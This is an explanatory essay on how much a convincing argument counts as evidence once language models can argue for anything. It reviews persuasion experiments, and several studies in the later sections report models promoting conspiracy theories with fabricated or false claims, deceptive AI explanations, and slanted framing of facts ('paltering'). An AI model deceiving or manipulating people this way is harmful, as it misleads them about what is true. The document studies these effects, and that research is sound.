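# The evidential value of arguments once AI can argue convincingly for anything

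## When does an argument count as evidence?

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion they are meant to support. People who cannot settle a question directly often take a good argument for a claim as a sign that the claim is true. This makes sense if good arguments are harder to find for false claims than for true ones. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, put that assumption in doubt because they can produce a fluent, orderly case for almost any position at almost no cost. How much evidence a convincing argument still provides is partly a question for experiments and partly one for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

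Suppose a reader reads an essay arguing that children who go to school four days a week get better exam results than children who go for five. She had assumed the opposite, but the essay is clear, cites studies and answers the objections that occur to her, and by the end she thinks the claim is probably true. Then she learns that a language model wrote it on request, and that when the same user asked for the other side, the model wrote an equally good essay arguing that the short week does harm. She has found no mistake in the first essay. How much evidence did it give her that its claim is true?

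Chatbots will readily argue for opposite conclusions. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids*, a draft paper on persuasive AI, points out that a chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong and, if the user asks, that there is nothing wrong with it. Willems (2026), in *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong*, describes a model making equally persuasive cases for a startup to pursue large corporate customers and to stay with small ones. Ruben, in *i love to be right*, retells a story about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who spent four hours refining a blog post with a language model and found the result convincing. He then asked the model to argue the opposite, and it convinced him of that too.

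### Soundness and convincingness

Logicians call an argument valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still be absurd, because validity doesn't require the premises to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true.

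An argument is convincing if it moves its listener towards the conclusion, whether or not it is sound. This depends on the listener, so the same argument may convince one person and not another. Sanson, in *Philosophy 112*, gives his students this example: some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, so no ducks are mammals. Every line is true and the argument is easy to accept, but the conclusion does not follow from the premises. If "ducks" is replaced with "pets", the premises remain true but the conclusion becomes false.

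Sound arguments can fail to convince, too. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, then offers a switch to the other closed door. The first pick is right one time in three, and switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, so switching wins two times in three. This argument is sound, but many people refuse to believe it when they first hear it.

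If one of the reader's two essays concludes that the short week helps and the other that it harms, then by these definitions they cannot both be sound. At least one must contain a false premise or a bad step, but she does not know which. Even finding the flaw would not tell her whether the short week helps, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

But most essays offer premises that make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, so the premises on both sides can all be true. One essay cites the districts where results rose after the change, while the other cites those where they fell. McKenna calls it a truism that good arguments exist on several sides of most disputed questions. The reader could check every line of both essays, find nothing wrong, and still have been misled by whichever one she read first.

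### What the essay contains, and the fact that it exists

She can learn from the content of the essay, such as a study she had not heard of or a connection between facts that she had not made. Once she has checked these, it no longer matters who wrote them. She can also learn from the fact that someone was able to produce the essay. If a case this good would be hard to make for a false claim, then its existence is some evidence that the claim is true, even before she checks any premises.

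Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, distinguishes the two with a story in *The Bottom Line*. One of two boxes at an auction holds a diamond, and the outside of each box gives imperfect hints. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays him more. The owner of box B pays more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of his page that the diamond is in box B, then fills the space above with all the signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes first, and only then writes down an 85 percent probability that the diamond is in B.

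The two pages may look much alike. But if the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different figure, while the arguer would have changed his conclusion only if the other owner had outbid his client. Yudkowsky concludes that the arguer's bottom line is evidence of which owner paid more, and is evidence about the diamond only to the extent that bidding more correlates with having it.

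The blue stamp on the box is still some evidence, however. A sequel by Yudkowsky, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, distinguishes two kinds of listener. One can examine the box and add up all the signs. The other has only the word of an arguer who must tell the truth but may leave things out, and so has to ask how the arguer chose what to say. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the three-door puzzle, in which the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. Her best choice depends on the host's rule, though she sees the same empty room in each case. If he always opens an empty door that she did not pick, she should switch. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when her first pick was right, she should stay.

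Yudkowsky's story may understate the evidence that hired arguers provide. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, dkl9 (2023) objects that convincing arguments are difficult to make, and that for many false claims a clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot make one. His success is therefore some evidence for the claim, even though he chose his conclusion in advance. The objection seems right for human advocates, but it assumes ordinary resources, and a language model gives anyone with an internet connection much more.

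### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a dog barks 90% of the time when somebody is at the gate and 30% of the time when nobody is, a bark is three times as likely with a visitor as without one, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The neighbour's dog barks 90% of the time either way, so its ratio is 1 and its barking is not evidence about visitors, however loud it is. A ratio below 1 would be evidence against a visitor.

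The ratio determines how much a listener should change her belief, but what she should conclude also depends on what she believed before. People who rarely have visitors should still expect to find nobody at the gate after the first dog barks.

For the school essay, the observation is that the reader has come across a case this good for the short week. If only a researcher with favourable data could have written the essay, the reader would be much more likely to come across it if the short week helps than if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is well above 1. If a model would have written it on request either way, the ratio is close to 1, though how close depends on whether true claims still get somewhat better essays. The studies in the essay have their own likelihood ratios, which depend on how the studies were run and selected.

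Evidential force is how much hearing an argument should change a listener's confidence in its conclusion, and it varies between listeners. Someone who already knew every study cited in an essay, and had thought through what follows from them, should not change their confidence at all after reading it. Someone who cannot follow the statistics has little to go on except that the essay exists and who is behind it.

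AI makes excellent essays for false claims more common, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, so a reader learns less from the fact that such an essay exists. This threatens what she can learn from the essay's content less directly, because the number of essays AI writes doesn't change whether a premise is true or a step is valid, though she may not have time to check them all.

### Defeaters

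John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* distinguishes two ways that information can defeat a reason for believing something, and this distinction helps explain how the news about the second essay affects the first. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater removes the reason's support for the conclusion without being a reason against it. In Pollock's example, a viewer believes an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it, which could make a white object look red too. She no longer has grounds for thinking that it would look red only if it were red, but this gives her no reason to think it is some other colour, since, as Pollock notes, red things also look red in red light.

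Learning that one system wrote both essays is like learning about the red light. It gives the reader reason to doubt that the first essay would be this good only if its claim were true, but no reason to think that the short week harms anybody. Someone who concludes that the claim must be false because a machine wrote the essay has mistaken an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one. If the second essay reports a large study in which results fell, that study is a rebutting defeater, and the reader has to weigh it against the studies in the first.

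Sometimes listeners have reason to doubt their own judgement. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how good one's evidence or reasoning is. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, shortens this to "evidence about evidence" and notes that philosophers have used the term in more than one way. In a standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while the sufferer feels perfectly clear-headed. She knows that pilots doing such calculations at that height get the right answer only half the time.

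Aisha's altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, yet flying on over the Pacific would seem reckless. Unlike the viewer in the red light case, who can tell herself that she responded sensibly to what she saw, Aisha has to wonder whether the gauges ever supported her conclusion. A colleague on the ground with the same figures has no reason to share her doubt.

Karpathy's experience, if Ruben has the story right, has elements of both. He knows the model will argue either side, so a good case from it gives him less reason to believe the claim. He also found both cases convincing, which gives him reason to distrust his own sense of being convinced, at least on that question. An expert who could see exactly where one of the cases went wrong would have much less reason for such doubt.

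Some philosophers don't accept that higher-order evidence should change what a person believes about the world. They hold that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel, because her gauges do support that conclusion. Sophie Horowitz objects, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that Aisha could then repeat the exercise many times, count each confident answer as a success, and build up an excellent track record without ever checking the tank. A reader could do the same with a hundred persuasive essays and conclude that she is an excellent judge of essays. This is a strong reason for taking the doubt into account. But Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield both point out that someone who reasoned correctly, and then discounts her conclusion because she might not have, ends up further from the truth than if she had ignored the warning.

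People can also misuse this doubt. Yudkowsky warns that "my opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument for anyone who wants to keep their existing beliefs. He adds that if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

McKenna treats persuasion as influence without force, coercion or manipulation, and takes his definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if the persuader brings about the change only by giving reasons, the listener changes her mind because she recognises some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. Since a language model may have no intentions, McKenna attributes them to the people who deploy it.

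The definition excludes simple deference. If a man comes to believe that higher taxes will hurt the economy just because his favourite political commentator thinks so, the commentator has influenced him but, on McKenna's account, has not persuaded him, because the commentator gave him no reasons. Rational persuasion gives listeners reasons they can inspect, and when it succeeds, it does so because they inspect them.

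Manipulation bypasses that inspection. Philosophers disagree about how to define it, but some cases are clear. For example, a shopping site might use a false countdown clock to hurry a buyer into a purchase. The clock gives her no true reason to buy, and the trick fails once she knows the clock is false.

The school essays have no countdown clock, all their reasons are on the page, and whoever commissioned them could meet all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions. They could still mislead a reader. Willems explains that a model can mislead without inventing any facts, by accepting the user's framing of the question, developing one answer fluently and omitting the strongest argument against it. A reader with enough skill and time will find a false premise or a bad inference by inspecting the reasons, but is much less likely to discover a study that the essay leaves out. Karpathy found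 out how much could be said against his blog post only because he asked.

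## How persuasive are language models compared with people?

A hired advocate's success in arguing for a claim is evidence for it only if convincing arguments are hard to make. That was dkl9's assumption about human advocates with ordinary resources, and since 2023 researchers have been testing whether it also holds for language models. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political claim, read a message or hold a conversation meant to persuade them of it, and then rate their agreement again.

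Most early studies found language models about as persuasive as ordinary people, though newer models have long overtaken the ones they tested. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai and colleagues, posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025) showed that a model's short messages could shift opinions on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. In 2024 Durmus and colleagues found arguments by the model Claude 3 Opus about as persuasive as human ones, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). Salvi and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal 2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than lay people in some conditions. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also found near parity. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises one by Huang and Wang from 2023, covering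 121 experiments. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) describes another from 2025, in which the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set language models against much stronger opponents. Most of the researchers were at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people who were recruited through a survey website and paid about £12 an hour to take part.

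In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or a model. Half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, and the shifts below are differences from that group. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

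The researchers found good lay persuaders by holding a four-round tournament among 1,154 people and inviting back roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift they produced (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
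|---|---|---|---|
| 132 lay people | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected lay people | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 bonus per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, same prizes, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | As before, with a bonus of about £10 per conversation and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
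| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by an estimated one point, which could easily be chance.

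Even the most persuasive person, a coached debater, shifted listeners' views by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than the models' average. Among listeners who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

This weakens the idea that a convincing case shows that somebody skilled and well prepared made it. Anyone with access to these models can now get better results in a text chat than a champion debater who has done a day's research. But the debaters had chosen the ten stances, voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. A model's success with them is little evidence of how well it would argue for a position that is hard to defend.

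The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the model increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

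Participants can easily give away a pound they have just received, so the result may not hold for larger sums. Changing people's opinions and getting them to act can also be different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to get people to sign real British petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at producing political action.

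### Speed and the number of claims

Most of the models' lead over the debaters seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited models to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, the estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

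The models were as persuasive as coached champions even at that pace, so speed does not fully explain their skill. The experiment's rules may also have slowed the humans more than real life would, because nobody could paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

Speed matters less for a written essay, like the one about the four-day school week, because the reader never sees how long the writer took. A person with a week to write could cite as many studies as a model could. For essays, language models mainly change how much the writing costs to produce.

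At full speed, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their views. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and models.

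This is a correlation, and the researchers can't say why it holds. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. That habit was reasonable when someone who could cite so many relevant facts had probably studied the subject, but it is unreliable when the speaker can produce three dozen claims on any subject in fifteen minutes.

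An earlier study had already pointed to information as the main source of persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. The preprint lists 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000. Conversations moved people by about nine points on average. They were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in another, which implies that the message alone moved readers by about seven points.

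The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Models moved people by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which means presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

Personalisation also did little, despite widespread fears about it. Giving models information about a listener's views or background, or training them on such information, added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and it found no clear benefit from interaction. The second result conflicts with the larger study's result for conversations.

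If generic arguments persuade nearly as well as tailored ones, many people will read much the same arguments. That makes checking easier, because one person who finds a false claim can warn the others. No one else would be there to check an argument written privately for one person.

This persuasive skill also doesn't depend on having the largest model. In the 19-model study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were the same size and differed only in the further training that developers give a model after its initial training on text. The researchers also paired a small, freely available model with a second one that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine,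 level with one of the GPT-4o versions. Restrictions by the large AI companies would therefore do little to keep convincing arguments scarce.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 19-model study, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of professionals. But accuracy fell where persuasiveness rose. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

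The falsehoods themselves probably did not persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its inaccurate claims became slightly more common, but it was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", David Rand, one of the senior authors, told Science News. More likely, a model that produces as many relevant facts as it can starts to get some of them wrong.

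Listeners in the 2026 experiments did not notice false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

So for a listener who checked nothing, the sense that a case was well supported was a poor guide to whether the support was real. Checking would have helped, but at two minutes per claim, it would take about an hour and a quarter to check the 37 claims in an average conversation with a model. People can defend a true conclusion with false claims, so whether models are also less persuasive when the conclusion itself is false is a separate question.

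### The same technology on both sides

The ten policy stances have no agreed right answer, and the models argued for only one side of each. Election experiments are closer to the case of the reader with two essays, because models argued for both candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai say a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though that is a different measure.

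The models had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points, according to an AFP report in the newspaper Vanguard. Roughly one in ten respondents in those countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. Rand cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

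The models again persuaded people mainly with facts, and those told not to use facts were far less persuasive. Most of the models' factual claims were accurate. Models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning candidates, even though both were told to stick to the facts.

The models could move voters towards either candidate, so a voter who came away more impressed by one candidate had learned little from that feeling except which candidate the researchers had assigned the model to support. The model was like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, except that random assignment decided which side it argued, instead of an auction.

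Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This gave them a reason to discount how good its case sounded, but their views still shifted. Some of that shift may have been a sensible response to new information. The experiments can't show how much, because the researchers did not measure how far each voter's views ought to have shifted.

Much of the effect wears off. About a third of the shift in the American election experiment remained after a month, and 36–42% in the 19-model study. The contest with the debaters had a follow-up in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among the people who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading suggests that a single conversation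 rarely settles what somebody thinks. It does not show that the arguments were bad, since people forget good reasons too.

### From experiments to the world

All of these experiments used participants who were willing to sit and read, and campaigners struggle to find such people. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is hard. He reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48–75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful but limited saving. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also leaves open whether people would hold long, information-heavy conversations with a model outside a survey.

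The attention problem is a good reason to expect fewer changed minds than the experiments might suggest. It has little bearing on how much an argument should count as evidence for someone who has already heard it. What the reader of the school essay should believe after reading it does not depend on how many other people scrolled past it.

Participants paid £12 an hour to chat have little to lose by being wrong, and might examine claims more carefully before making a decision in their own lives. If so, the experiments underestimate how well listeners can tell true claims from false ones.

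The conversations were also all in writing and between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may do better face to face, or with listeners who already know and trust them, and that experienced salespeople or politicians might have been harder to beat. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much broader idea of persuasion that includes building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people. Linch's examples of the best human persuaders include Henry Kissinger at diplomacy and Bill Clinton talking politics in person. Linch thinks current models probably do not out-persuade professionals in the world at large, but finds this surprisingly hard to know.

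The experiments don't show that advice a friend gives in person has lost its value as evidence. But they tested text, which is where people are most likely to encounter a model's arguments, often without knowing that a model wrote them.

Tadepalli goes further, concluding that success in a study does not translate into success outside it. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. His conclusion may be premature, because an effect of a point or two would be hard to detect in an election result. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Still, the lack of visible effects does count against the more dramatic predictions of mass persuasion.

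It matters much less to the question of evidence. If two rival campaigns use equally good models, their effects on the vote may largely cancel out, and an observer would see almost no effect of AI on public opinion. But each voter would still hear excellent arguments for both sides, and so would have little reason to treat the quality of either case as a sign that it was right.

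## Do language models persuade less well when they argue for something false?

If an advocate convinces listeners just as often with false claims as with true ones, her success is no evidence that she is right. If she convinces 60% of listeners with true claims and only 20% with false ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a convinced listener who began undecided should think the claim about 75% likely to be true. A persuader's truth advantage is how much better they do with true claims than with false ones. Even if a model were extremely persuasive, being convinced by it would still be some evidence for its claim if its truth advantage were large.

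To test whether language models persuade less well when they argue for something false, researchers need claims with known answers, and they need to choose at random which side the model argues. Experiments on elections and policy can't test this, because nobody can mark a preferred candidate right or wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a suitable experiment, in which 1,192 Americans rated news headlines and trivia statements before and after reading a verdict from GPT-3, which is much older than today's models. Explanations for the wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. But the researchers had selected the explanations so that the honest and deceptive sets contained similar shares of logically valid ones. If true claims are easier to argue for validly, that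 selection would have hidden this advantage of arguing for the truth.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 3,996 American adults in four studies. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated the theory again after the conversation. An AI fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

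In Study 1, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and the results were much the same. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to.

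| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
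| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The last three rows come from Study 4, which tested newer models with their usual safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. Claude was more persuasive when arguing for the theories than against them, while Gemini was more persuasive against them. Grok raised belief in the theories by about 21 points, even though the fact-checker rated more than four-fifths of its supporting claims false.

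Listeners in Study 1 also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. They said the model promoting the theory gave them more new information and was less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people had picked theories they half believed, so a model arguing against the theory had to contradict them. Study 2 showed the same pattern, but a pooled analysis of all four studies, limited to conversations in which the model did as instructed, favoured the model arguing against. These mixed results suggest that a listener's impression of an argument's strength is not a reliable sign of which side is true.

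### What a large change of mind is worth

In Study 1, large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory, a difference that the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 (16 divided by 7). A listener who first thought it 50% likely that the model was arguing for the truth, and then moved at least 40 points, should now think it about 70% likely.

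That ratio applies only to the listeners who moved that far, about one in nine. For those who moved less or not at all, the ratio is 84% divided by 93%, or 0.9, so how far they moved is only very slight evidence that the model was on the wrong side.

Even the figure of 2.3 may be too high. The researchers looked at the spread of results only after they had the data, although debunking also produced more of the large shifts in the later studies. The scale may have exaggerated the difference too. People started at an average of 55 out of 100, so more of them probably had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40. The true side was also almost always the side against the theory, and it may be easier to talk people out of a dramatic story than into one, whether or not the story is true.

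### Accurate claims only

In Study 3, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They had not preregistered this study separately, so they call its results exploratory. The instruction hardly changed the effect of arguing against the theories, but the rise in belief when the model argued for them fell to 4.55 points.

Much of this drop occurred because the model sometimes didn't argue for the theory. It failed to do so in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often argued against the theory once it had started to lay out accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did as instructed, it was 64% as persuasive as standard GPT-4o without the accuracy instruction. Costello and colleagues then compared only conversations in which the model would have argued either side. They found a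 truth advantage of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1), so the advantage may be close to zero.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in Study 4, behaved this way without any accuracy instruction. It promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, argued against the theory in most of the others, and lowered belief by 14 points on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied in 88–97% of conversations, so anyone who wants a case for a conspiracy theory can choose a model that will write it. If every model behaved like GPT-5.2, convincing cases for false claims would be rarer, and a convincing case would be better evidence that a claim is true.

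False claims could account for some of the remaining 4.55 points, since the fact-checker still rated 5.9% of the model's supporting claims false. But false claims do not seem to have been necessary to raise belief. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the case for the theory still raised belief by 5.1 points in Study 3 and by 11.5 in Study 2, which is almost the same as the Study 2 average.

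They call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. For example, a model could accurately describe a past government cover-up and let the listener infer that the present case is similar. Each sentence would pass a fact-check, so checking the claims individually would not protect the listener.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) examined how models slant a fixed set of facts. In each of 160 invented scenarios, 12 model configurations received three facts in favour of a decision, such as buying a financial product, and three against. Each wrote a neutral summary and then a summary for an institution that wanted a particular outcome. In the second summary, the models tended to put the favourable facts earlier and to word the facts in ways that suited the institution, such as describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". They hardly ever dropped more of the unfavourable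 facts.

The models in the conspiracy studies had much more freedom because they could draw on anything they had learned, so what they left out may have mattered more. Giannouris and colleagues also measured only the summaries, not their effect on readers. A conversation with a high average for accuracy can still contain one false claim that accounts for most of the persuasion. Selection and framing probably explain most of the remaining effect, but no experiment here isolates their effect.

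### Correction

After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the conversation and rebutted each false claim. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2 it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. One participant in Study 2 put their belief in the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49% before the model argued for it, 99% afterwards, and 10% after the correction.

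In Study 4, the people a model had argued *out* of a theory also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the first conversation persisted. So true claims do gain an advantage when someone reviews the argument and removes what is false.

The conditions for correction were unusually good, however. The correction came immediately, in another persuasive conversation that argued against the theory, and participants were told that the first model might have deceived them. Outside an experiment, someone who commissions a misleading argument is unlikely to point out its errors afterwards. A correction would presumably also have less to refute if the misleading argument contained only true statements.

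### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid listeners to be right, whereas people chatting about the moon landing lose nothing if they are wrong. Of the 1,242 people they recruited, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, while the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced.

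For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the correct answer and fell by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the rise and the fall were both 7.8 points. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for the correct answer and fell by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one.

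On these figures, Claude's arguments changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A quiz taker who knew only that Claude had changed her mind should have thought it a little more likely than not that she had moved away from the truth.

Liu and colleagues point out, though, that when people already get 70% right, their accuracy has more room to fall than to rise. A rough calculation can adjust for this. Without help, people would have gotten about 30 of every 100 answers wrong and about 70 right. Claude's truthful arguments corrected 12 of the wrong answers, or about 41%, and its deceptive arguments turned 15 of the right answers wrong, or about 22%. By this measure, Claude was nearly twice as effective when it argued for the truth, and the human persuaders were more than twice as effective when they did, at 26% versus 11%.

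Both calculations can be right because they measure different things. People who disagree with a true claim are easier to persuade than people who disagree with a false one. But when most people start out right, a persuader who argues for true and false answers equally often has many more chances to mislead people than to correct them.

The advantage in the second calculation may come mainly from what listeners already knew. It is harder to talk people out of a trivia answer they remember than out of a wrong guess, which they have little reason to defend. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, likewise found a clear truth advantage only among listeners who were already confident.

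Quiz takers also became less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers as they went on. The share who did fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while acceptance of its correct answers did not clearly change. People who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. They appear to have noticed some of Claude's mistakes and adjusted, at least on questions they knew enough about.

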